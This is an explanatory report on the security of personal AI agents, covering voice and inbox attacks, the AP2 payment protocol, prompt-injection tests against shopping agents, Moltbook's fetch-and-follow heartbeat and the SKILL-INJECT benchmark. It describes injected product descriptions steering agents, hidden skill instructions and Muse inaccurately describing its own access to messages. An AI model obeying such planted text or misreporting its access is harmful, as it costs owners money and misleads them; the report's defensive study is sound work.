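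People who answer the phone can also judge a caller by voice, though this is becoming less useful. Biometric Update's *Trust in the age of agentic AI* covers a 2025 webinar by Pindrop, which works on detecting faked voices. The speakers described cloned voices that could hold a conversation in real time, and said a simple search turns up more than 2,400 text-to-speech engines. They also said one call in every 599 is fraudulent. That figure covers fraud in general, so it doesn't show how many callers used a cloned voice. Pindrop also has an interest in the problem looking large.

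Many voice systems transcribe speech and pass only the text to the language model, so an agent may never receive the caller's voice. The transcript loses the accent, hesitation and background noise, so the model can't use them to tell even a bad voice clone from the real person. A model that processes audio directly has these cues, but it would still need a reliable sample of the real person's voice to compare with the caller's.

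Speech is another way for untrusted content to enter the context window. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the agent to chat apps, accepts audio, images and video as well as text, so a spoken command can do what a written one does. If the transcript doesn't record who said what, the model can't distinguish the owner's words from those of someone else in the room or the television.

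Some voicemail services email the owner a transcript of each message. That email comes from the phone company's own domain and passes DMARC, so a stranger's words arrive inside a properly authenticated message, just as they do when a person forwards a stranger's email in good faith.

### The flaw in Muse's dictation

An attacker can also take over an agent through the software that handles the owner's speech, without imitating the owner's voice. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, disclosed such a flaw in Muse's Mac app on 21 September 2026. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the app had an undocumented setting that determined where it sent speech for transcription. Malware running under the owner's Mac account could change the setting and capture the authentication token, a string of characters the app presents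 to show it is acting for the owner.

Whoever held the token could control the agent. Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and to start a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta responded within a day by removing the setting from the public version of the app.

The attacker first needed malware on the Mac, which is already a serious problem for the owner. But the malware needed no special macOS permissions, and the demonstrated attack reached a second device through the agent. The demonstration also shows that checking the sender has limits, because commands that carry a valid token look like the owner's. Wang and colleagues describe a similar risk in OpenClaw, where authentication at the gateway is closely tied to control over what the agent executes.

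### Why the inbox opens other accounts

Websites also use email and text messages to check a customer's identity. When a customer forgets a password, the site usually sends a link or a short code to the email address on file and lets whoever uses it choose a new password. Many sites also send a one-time code by text or email when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. These checks rely on nobody except the customer reading the customer's messages, which is no longer true once a personal agent has access to them.

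An agent with access to an inbox may be able to reset the passwords of the owner's bank and shopping accounts, even if the owner never connected those accounts to the agent or mentioned them. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, makes this point in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*. His company sells identity products, but the argument follows from how password resets work.

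Hiding passwords from the model, as Muse does, doesn't solve this, because a reset code arrives as ordinary text in an email, and the agent has to read email to be useful. Software could remove such codes before the model sees them, but then the agent couldn't complete logins that need one, and owners want it to log in to websites.

Two reports about Instinct from September 2026 show how confusing this can be for owners. In one, the agent took a login code from Gmail. The other concerned a two-factor alert (a warning about a login that needs a second proof of identity) for a login that appeared to come from Iran. Services usually estimate the location in such an alert from the internet address of the computer logging in. An agent running in the cloud has a different address from its owner, so a login the owner wanted can look foreign. Location databases also contain mistakes, and thieves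 can disguise their addresses. The country named in an alert is therefore weak evidence of who was logging in. Owners who get used to strange alerts caused by an agent may also ignore one caused by a thief.

Owners may not know whether an agent can read their text messages. On 19 September, Meta's Muse agent suggested an article to Jason Aten, a technology journalist at Inc., based on a private conversation in Apple's Messages app. When Aten asked how it knew about the conversation, Muse replied that it had read the notifications on the Mac's screen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Aten then found signs that Muse had been syncing the Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462.

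Meta disputes that Muse read the messages without permission. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Meta replied that an owner must both grant the app full disk access and switch on the Messages connector. David Singleton of Meta's AI division acknowledged that Muse had described its own access wrongly. Aten maintains that full disk access was off, and the dispute remains unresolved. A Mac's message history often includes the codes that banks and other services send by text, and an owner who asked Muse whether it could see them might have got a wrong answer.

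A company's own AI can give a code to the wrong person too. Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes a video that hackers released at the end of May. It appeared to show someone asking Meta's support assistant to link a new email address to another person's account. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, so the code proved only that the attacker could read mail sent there.

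The hackers said that the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password. Krebs on Security wrote that even a code sent by text would probably have stopped it. A texted code gives less protection to someone whose agent reads text messages, because an attacker who can steer the agent may be able to get the code. Passkeys and physical security keys avoid this problem because they don't send a code that the agent could read.

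### When the agent makes the call

Muse can also phone businesses in the US and talk to whoever answers. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* gives examples such as booking a haircut or getting quotes from contractors. The person who answers has to work out who is calling and on whose behalf. A hairdresser hardly needs to know, because the worst likely outcome is a missed appointment.

An insurer or a bank has more to lose. Gadget Flow's *First impressions* retells an early tester's account of having Muse call a dental insurer. Muse read out the tester's member number, waited on hold and called the tester back when a person answered. Bringing the tester onto the line was a good idea, because the member number showed only that the caller knew it. Someone who had found the number on a discarded letter could have had an agent make the same call.

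Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that some US banks had tracked agents contacting their call centres or taking actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions in the account. One executive said it was hard to tell agents apart, and to tell an authorised agent from one that had got in without permission.

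The evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources and includes no count of the calls. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that the agents were largely following their users' instructions, without the bank's permission. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly distinguished agents that customers had authorised from agents that amount to a cyberattack. That distinction is reasonable, but the employee who answers the phone may have no way to tell which kind of agent is calling.

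American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* attributes the problem to identity checks that banks designed for humans. An agent may call from its provider's number, and even an A attestation then doesn't show which customer it is acting for. The agent may find the answers to security questions in the customer's email, and it may also be able to read a code that the bank texts to the customer's phone. Fraud-detection software checks for synthetic voices like the agent's, so an agent with the customer's full permission can look more suspicious than a human thief.

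The bank could contact the customer through a channel that the agent can't operate, such as an approval screen in the bank's app. For regular use, Bhargava proposes in Tom's Guide that agents have their own identities, with permissions limited to what they need. Banks already do something similar when a customer registers a relative under a power of attorney. The bank then knows the relative's name and what the relative may do.

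With registration, the bank would know whose agent was calling and what the owner generally allowed it to do, but not whether the owner wanted this particular call. CBS News mentions an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. That agent could have been genuine, registered and entitled to discuss the account, and the account holder would still not have known about the complaint.

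## Payments: what a signed authorisation proves

An agent can have permission to use an account without being authorised to make a particular payment. It can also have both and still make a payment its owner didn't want. The agent that paid the fake plumbing invoice had permission to use the account, and the owner's standing instruction to pay household bills arguably authorised the $240, but the money went to a criminal instead of the plumber the owner wanted to pay.

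A password is evidence of permission to use an account, and a signature is evidence that someone authorised a payment, but neither shows that the owner wanted the payment. To establish that, a bank or shop would need to know what the owner intended and whether the information behind the choice was true, and it usually knows neither.

### Four ways for an agent to pay

With a shared bank login, the owner gives the agent a username and password. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that the bank's systems can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. If the agent transfers $5,000 when the owner only asked for the balance, the bank's log shows the customer making the transfer.

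An agent paying with a stored card uses a number that the owner has saved with a shop or with the agent's maker. It can spend up to the card's limit but can't empty a savings account. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that customers who have a login don't usually have to prove their identity again, so the shop can't tell whether the owner or somebody else is buying.

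A limited virtual card is a separate card number that draws on the owner's real account. The issuer can restrict it to one purchase, one shop or a fixed amount, so a stolen number is worth little. Muse's single-use numbers work this way. Painter recommends a separate checking account with a small balance, which is simpler. Neither arrangement controls what the agent buys, so an agent using a card limited to $150 can still buy the wrong item within that limit.

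A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. It can include the terms of the purchase, which several parties check before any money moves.

| Method | What the bank or shop can verify | What limits a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bank login | Someone entered the right password | The balance and the bank's own transfer limits |
| Stored card | The card is valid | The card's limit and fraud checks |
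| Limited virtual card | The charge fits the restrictions on that number | The amount, shop or number of uses |
| Signed mandate | The purchase fits terms that carry a valid signature | Whatever conditions the user approved |

### AP2 with the user present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for mandates, in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is continuing work on the standard.

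AP2 relies on digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and changing a single character of the document produces a different hash. A mandate that contains the hash of an order therefore matches only that order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, though one company can fill several of them:

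- **Shopping agent:** finds products, puts the order together and carries out the purchase.
- **Merchant:** sells the goods and signs the final order.
- **Credential provider:** holds the user's payment details, as a digital wallet does, and releases them for a purchase.
- **Merchant payment processor:** takes the payment on the shop's behalf.
- **Trusted surface:** the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms. It has to run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.

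There are two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Either can be open, meaning it sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, meaning it approves one specific order.

With the user present, AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase roughly as follows:

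1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the final order.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the user has, and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates. The trusted surface displays them and asks the user to approve, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs the closed mandates, each of which contains the hash of the merchant's signed order.
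5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a code that stands in for the card details.
6. The merchant receives the token and the Checkout Mandate, compares them with the current order and starts the payment.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. It and the merchant then return signed receipts.

The user sees and approves the final order, so the result is close to an ordinary online checkout. AP2 notes that a traditional checkout page can often replace these steps.

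### AP2 with the user absent

If the user will be absent when the agent makes a purchase, they have to approve the conditions before there is an order to review. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100.

The agent proposes conditions, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers, and the trusted surface shows them to the user. If the user approves, the trusted surface signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The open Payment Mandate also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so nobody can pair it with a different Checkout Mandate.

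The user can now leave. When the agent finds something suitable, the merchant signs the order as before, but this time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open mandates. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's conditions, and the merchant checks the goods. If the merchant can't tell whether the order meets the conditions, it can ask for the user to come back and approve it.

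| Signature | What it binds | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's, on the order | The merchant to these items at these prices | The product descriptions the agent read |
| User's, on closed mandates | The user's approval to this exact order and payment | Alternatives the user never saw |
| User's, on open mandates | A set of conditions to one agent's key | Which item the agent will choose |
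| Agent's, on closed mandates | One order to the user's conditions | Why the agent chose that order |
| Processor's, on the payment receipt | The outcome of the payment to the mandate | Whether the goods suit the user |

The user's signature may not come from a key the user holds. In one of AP2's two models, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user approves. The signature then proves that the company says the user approved, and everyone else has to trust what the company showed the user and what it recorded.

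### A $150 limit and a $140 drill

AP2's general documentation presents signed proof of intent as a direct answer to agents that misunderstand a request or invent product details. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* is more modest. It assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If an attacker gets an agent to choose a malicious product, ordinary code limits the damage by checking the order against the user's conditions.

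Suppose an owner asks their agent to buy a cordless drill for no more than $150, then goes out for the day. The open mandates name the shop, the type of product and the $150 maximum. The shop sells a $100 drill, which the owner would choose, and a $140 drill with features the owner doesn't need. The description of the $140 drill falsely states that the manufacturer has discontinued the $100 drill and replaced it with this one. The agent believes the description and orders the $140 drill.

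- The merchant's signature is valid, because the shop really is offering this drill for $140.
- The owner's signature is valid, because the owner did approve a cordless drill for up to $150.
- The agent's signature is valid, and its key matches the one in the open mandates.
- The hashes match, because both closed mandates refer to the $140 order.
- The order meets the conditions: it is a cordless drill from the right shop, and $140 is less than $150.

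The payment goes through. Every check gave the correct answer, and the owner has spent $40 more than necessary.

The $150 limit still helped. It would have stopped the agent from ordering a $900 drill, and it kept the owner from spending over $50 more than the $100 model cost. If the shop had sent a box of gravel, the owner would have lost the full price, but no more than $150. A limit of $110 would have stopped the $140 order, but the owner would have needed to know roughly what the right drill cost. It would also have blocked the $100 drill if its price had legitimately risen to $115.

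Even the $150 cap is only firm for a single order. A manipulated agent could try to use the same open mandates to buy another $140 drill, which is also under the limit. Under AP2, agents aren't supposed to do this, and credential providers, card networks and processors may reject the second order but don't have to. If they all let it through, the owner pays $280 for two drills.

The owner might overpay by $40 even when at home to approve the purchase. The approval screen would show a drill for $140, and an owner who didn't know the $100 one was still on sale would have no reason to object.

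### How often agents fall for it

In the first published test, *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash in January, following AP2's original version. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times under each condition. With honest listings, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one listing contained a hidden instruction to rank it first, that product came first in all ten runs, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to expose another customer's data in two of ten runs. The attacks can work, but these results come from one request on one model, and the ranking test ended before any purchase.

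Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) published much larger tests in September in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2 and placed hostile text in a merchant's product descriptions. The user was honest, and the attacker controlled only the merchant's side.

| Attack | What the text makes the agent do | Success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
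| Vault Whisper | Look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Branded Whisper | Add an item, change a price or redirect the payment | 56% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Selection Whisper | Choose the dearer of two genuine products | 73.3% of 90 scenarios | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

The three rates come from more than one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the default in AP2's sample agents, and 3.1 is its successor. Selection Whisper worked in only 23.3% of scenarios on 2.5, so the upgrade to 3.1 made the agent much easier to mislead.

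The researchers reworded the attacks over three rounds. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper's rose from 14% to 34% to 56%. A criminal could do the same, so the final rates are fair estimates of what a persistent attacker can achieve, but they overstate how often a first attempt would succeed.

Vault Whisper leaks only a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which isn't enough to make a payment. The attack works because the agent can query the wallet about any customer it names. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug.

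Selection Whisper, the attack in the drill example, makes a false claim about stock or about which product replaces which. In the terms used earlier for invoices, it is a misreading, while the other two attacks are injections. It contains no command, so training a model to ignore commands in product descriptions doesn't help much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 promoted the attacker's product in 7 of 90 scenarios when the text contained a command, and in 9 of 32 when it contained a false claim. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

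Selection Whisper succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of scenarios across seventeen Google models. It succeeded in 41.1% with GPT-5.5 and in 1.2% with Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest another product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 67.1%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 61.9% after a cap on reply length was raised. An earlier score of zero was wrong because the cap had cut off the model's answers before the product's name.

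The result also depended on how the text reached the model. When Louck and colleagues pasted their strongest sentence into Google's consumer assistant, it rejected the sentence in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never recommended that product when the page lacked the sentence. These trials measured recommendations, which a user could still have rejected, but an agent shopping alone acts on its own recommendation.

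### What A-VIP blocks and what it flags

Louck and colleagues also built a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks compare records that AP2 already produces, or could easily produce, rather than trying to judge whether a product description is hostile.

A-VIP blocks Vault Whisper by preventing the agent from naming a customer when it asks for payment details. The wallet identifies the customer from the login session and returns a single-use token tied to that session, the cart and the merchant. An ordinary access check at the wallet would also stop the leak, as the researchers acknowledge, but it wouldn't stop someone from reusing a token elsewhere.

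To block Branded Whisper, the software saves a copy of the products and prices when the agent displays them, then compares it with the cart. It rejects a cart that contains an item the agent never displayed, a changed price, a total that doesn't add up or a different payee. In the researchers' tests, these checks rejected every type of altered cart and no legitimate ones.

The same checks rejected none of the 68 carts that Selection Whisper had corrupted, because each contained a genuine product at its displayed price. A-VIP can only flag the extra spending in these carts, by asking the user to confirm when they gave no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest matching product. This flagged all 68 carts. It also flagged all 16 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right one and the user had given no budget, but none of the 8 where the user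 had given one.

The drill example suggests that stating a budget can weaken protection, although the researchers present it as a way to remove needless prompts without losing protection. A-VIP treats a $150 budget as approval for anything up to $150, so the $140 drill would go through without a prompt. If the owner hadn't mentioned a budget, A-VIP would have asked about the drill.

Budgets work well when they are tight. The researchers applied AP2's conditions to the results of related attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling set at the displayed price stopped all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling missed all 597 unrequested extras that left the total unchanged. A-VIP's comparison with the displayed products would catch these. The sample agent for purchases with the user present sets none of these conditions, so a developer who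 copies it has to add them.

### When the limit itself is wrong

The owner of the drill signed the right limit, but *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) showed how an attacker could widen a limit before the user signs it.

In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The agent has a component that should warn the user if a draft mandate exceeds what they asked for, but a software update has loosened its instructions so that it accepts a plausible excuse. The merchant's catalogue contains one, a statement that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent drafts an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees the explanation, gets no warning and signs. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera,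 and every signature is valid.

The researchers propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and the lack of a payee restriction, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. For this to work, the trusted surface must get the limit directly from the user, because the merchant has altered the agent's version.

The camera attack combines three of the 48 threats that Aviv and colleagues catalogued. They rated eight threats as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying AP2. For each rating, they averaged two scores out of ten, one for conventional severity and one for how much the use of an agent makes matters worse, then multiplied the result by 0.97 because nobody has yet seen the attacks in real use. Poisoning what the agent reads before it drafts a mandate scored 8.3 and 6.5, which gives 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. The ratings measure how severe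 an attack would be without added defences, not how often attacks happen.

In another high-risk threat, a thief with a stolen card runs their own agent. In Google's sample code, the agent fills in a field of risk information that nobody signs, so it can falsely state that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. A payment processor that relies on this may skip the check. The agent can also enter a falsely low risk score, which may lead the credential provider to release the payment token. The researchers want the field to be part of the signed mandate and to come from an approved source, because signing it wouldn't be enough if the agent still wrote it.

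The researchers built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. All eight high-risk attacks worked on it. They didn't test whether a card network's or bank's own fraud checks would have caught the payments.

### The dispute over bank access

Personal agents can also pay through the owner's online banking, without a mandate. In October 2026, soon after Muse's launch, several large US financial companies moved to stop this.

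| Company | Restriction on outside agents | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, 13 October | No logging in with customers' passwords, moving money or paying bills | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Bank of America, 14 October | Limited access to consumer deposits while it settles who is liable | Approved connections that read balances |
| Citigroup, 16 October | No logging in to accounts or making transactions on its platforms | Limited read-only data through some providers |
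| Charles Schwab, 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Planned connections for balances and research, but not for moving money |

The banks' main argument is about control. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents", and according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab's chief executive said the company was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. That is a small number for a company of Schwab's size. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, drawing on Reuters and Axios, found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through AI agents' access to their accounts.

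Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash from a checking account, where the national average rate is 0.1%, to an account that pays 3.3% or more. *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (The Paypers, 2026) cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which the article describes as moving customers' funds to earn the most interest.

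In remarks quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), David Sacks conceded that customers who share a password with an agent may be breaking their bank's terms, but argued that banks should support agents that act on a customer's instructions. Sacks gave the example of American Express, which Muse users can connect through an authorised link that lets them limit or withdraw the agent's access. Meta is also developing a protocol called Poppy, which agents would use to tell a company that they are acting for a customer.

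The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Sacks called read-only access a sensible interim step and said that full access with a customer's password needs more caution. The banks' security argument is strong against shared passwords, which let an agent do everything the customer can, but weaker against a separate connection that has its own spending limit and that the bank could switch off.

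The questions regulators haven't settled include who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access to customers' data, according to National Law Review. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share this data free of charge with third parties the customers authorised, but a court blocked its enforcement. In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a proposed revision for White House review.

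### Who bears the loss

US law protects customers mainly against payments they didn't authorise. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, a customer who notifies the bank properly is typically liable for up to $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, and the card networks' own rules often reduce this to zero. The card issuer refunds the customer first, and can then recover the money from the merchant's side through a chargeback unless the merchant can show that the customer authorised the payment.

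These rules would probably apply if a thief used the owner's card through an agent the owner had never heard of. They fit the $140 drill badly, because the owner did authorise a purchase of up to $150. Painter told Kiplinger that banks consider the customer responsible for a purchase if the customer authorised an AI to act.

A signed mandate may make the owner's position harder, because it gives the merchant good evidence that the owner approved the conditions and that the order met them. The owner could try to return the drill, or complain that the shop had described its products falsely. But the mandates don't preserve the product description, which contained the false claim, so the owner would need a copy from somewhere else. AP2 specifies how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but leaves others to decide who pays.

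Banks are starting to set out in their terms whether account holders have authorised what their agents do. National Law Review reports that, from 1 January 2027, JPMorgan Chase's agreement will treat customers who give an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Wells Fargo changed its terms rather than block agents outright, and since 24 November its customers have used agents at their own risk. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* is worded a little more softly, saying that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

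A bank's terms don't necessarily decide what the law counts as unauthorised. An industry source told Reuters that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login voluntarily, an interpretation that favours the banks. But a customer who asked an agent to check a balance hasn't obviously agreed to a transfer. The Paypers reports that officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Bank of America is working with agent developers on liability rules, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

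American Express has gone furthest towards covering the agent's own mistakes. One of its executives told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody had worked out how to handle a purchase in which the agent was at fault but the merchant and the cardholder were not. The company plans to protect both of them. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) limits this protection to purchases where the agent is registered with the company and has sent it the customer's authenticated purchase intent. In spring 2026 the page described the protection as a future offering, although Kiplinger lists American Express as the only card provider currently offering such protection.

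Even then, a claim over the drill might be difficult. If the recorded intent was "a cordless drill for up to $150", the agent complied with it by buying the $140 model, and the owner would have to show that choosing that model was an error.

Meta offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* says it covers damage, loss, price drops and "other issues". That would help if the drill arrived broken or its price fell the following week, but it is unclear whether an owner could claim back the extra $40 spent because the agent relied on a false product description.

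## Instructions fetched from the internet

Self-updating instructions are standing instructions whose text can change after the owner has approved them, without the owner approving the change or, in some cases, seeing it. A signed mandate records the owner's conditions in a text that nobody can alter afterwards, but most of a personal agent's other instructions have no such protection.

The risk depends on who writes the new instructions. Some agents have a standing instruction to repeatedly download a document from a website and follow it, which is known as fetch-and-follow. Whoever runs the website writes that document. Agents also load skills from marketplaces, where a skill's publisher can release a new version at any time. An agent can also write instructions for itself in its memory or heartbeat file, but that is a separate problem because no outside publisher is involved.

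### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, made fetch-and-follow popular. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described the set-up on 30 January, two days after the site opened, when its home page showed 32,912 agents. Joining worked like this:

1. The owner sent the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's website and asked it to follow the instructions there.
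2. The file was a skill. The agent saved it in its skills folder with three companion files, one of which covered the heartbeat.
3. The agent registered an account and sent the owner a link, and the owner posted a tweet to prove that the agent was theirs.
4. The agent added an entry to HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, it downloaded a document from Moltbook, followed it and noted the time.

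After step 2 the agent had a copy of the heartbeat document on its own disk, where the owner could have read it. But the entry in step 4 made the agent fetch the current version from the website each time, so an owner who read the document on the first day wouldn't have known about any later changes.

Willison hoped that the site's owner would never abuse people's trust and that nobody would hack the site.

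The document itself was harmless. According to Glama's *Moltbook*, it instructed agents to check for a new version of the skill once a day, look at their private messages, read the feed, and consider posting if they hadn't done so for a day. It also instructed them to inform the owner only when necessary, for example if another agent asked to start a private conversation. So the people who wrote the agents' instructions also set the rules for when owners would hear about them. OpenClaw already hid routine heartbeat runs from the owner's chat window, and a hostile version could have instructed agents to report nothing.

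### What became of Moltbook

On 10 March 2026, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026), and Moltbook's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder quoted a Meta executive who valued Moltbook as a registry that ties each agent to a human owner. Existing users could keep using the site "temporarily".

Moltbook is probably still running, though the evidence is indirect. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reported around 2 million posts and over 13 million comments when Meta bought the site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. If both sources count the same things, agents kept posting well after the sale. *Quand les réseaux sociaux n'ont même plus besoin de nous* (Charles and Gherman, 2026) also described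 Moltbook in the present tense on 6 November, but that is weak evidence.

Fetch-and-follow is still in use after the publicity faded, and it has become more frequent. Implexa hosts a later copy of the Moltbook skill that sets the interval at 30 minutes instead of four hours. That matches OpenClaw's default heartbeat, so an agent on default settings would download the document up to 48 times a day, compared with at most six under the original entry.

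Other services have copied the idea. One is Moltpad, listed in Molt Directory, whose instructions have the agent edit its heartbeat file as soon as it installs the skill. At each check, the agent also compares version numbers and reinstalls the skill if the website has a newer version, so the skill and the fetched document can both change without the owner doing anything.

The automated scanner on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, flags the heartbeat entry in *Molt Skills* as a recurring routine that follows remote instructions. ClawHub also warns that Moltbook's operator could change how agents behave by editing the documents on its website.

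### The remote-control argument

Critics of fetch-and-follow argue that it amounts to remote control of the agent:

1. The agent obeys the document.
2. Someone other than the owner can change the document.
3. The agent holds the owner's authority: it can use the owner's accounts, files and money.
4. Therefore, whoever controls the document can use the owner's authority.

Irregular compares Moltbook to an "opt-in botnet". A botnet is a large group of computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually after infecting each one. Owners connect their agents to Moltbook themselves. A dishonest operator, or anyone who broke into the operator's systems, could then send the same instruction to every connected agent.

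The third premise is true of most agents but varies in degree. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a skill runs with the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent has already logged in to. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an owner's single approval of a skill covers everything it does in all later sessions. The paper cites a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers disguised a skill as a tool for making GIF images. Once the user had approved the tool, it ran real ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, without needing further approval.

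An owner can reduce this risk by giving the agent less access. The same skill can run in an isolated environment on one product and with all the user's rights on another. Willison noticed that people were buying separate Mac Minis for OpenClaw so that it couldn't damage their main computer, but then connecting the new machine to their real email.

### Would the model refuse?

The first premise holds only if the model follows harmful instructions. In February 2026, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested this in *SKILL-INJECT*. They inserted a harmful instruction into each of 23 otherwise legitimate skill files, for jobs such as editing presentations. A hostile edit to a trusted document would look much the same. They then gave coding agents an ordinary task that called for the skill and checked whether the agents also carried out the inserted instruction.

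The benchmark has 202 combinations of instruction and task. In 76, the instruction is one no agent should ever follow, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the password to a stranger. In the other 126, whether the agent should follow the instruction depends on the context. For example, uploading a backup of every document to an outside server is sensible if the server belongs to the user's employer, but theft if it belongs to a criminal.

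The results for the obviously harmful instructions varied widely. Each model ran in its maker's own coding software, with GPT in Codex, Claude in Claude Code and Gemini in Gemini CLI.

| Model | Obeyed in a single attempt | Obeyed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
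| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

For the five attempts, the researchers moved the instruction to different lines of the file. They also used a smaller set of instructions, so the columns are only roughly comparable. This explains how Haiku's rate could fall.

Models followed the context-dependent instructions more often, at rates from 41.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates overstate the problem, because an agent with no information about the backup server has no basis for refusing to use it. The researchers also ran the tests with an explicit rule against the action. The rule lowered the average rate across GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 26.1%.

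Agents followed 71.8% of the context-dependent instructions when the attacker put the harmful step in a script, compared with 53.8% when it was in the skill's text. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it first.

The first premise is therefore too strong. Agents obey some of the instructions they fetch, and how many depends on the model and on how plausible the instructions look. That is still enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of agents at once, even if half of them refuse.

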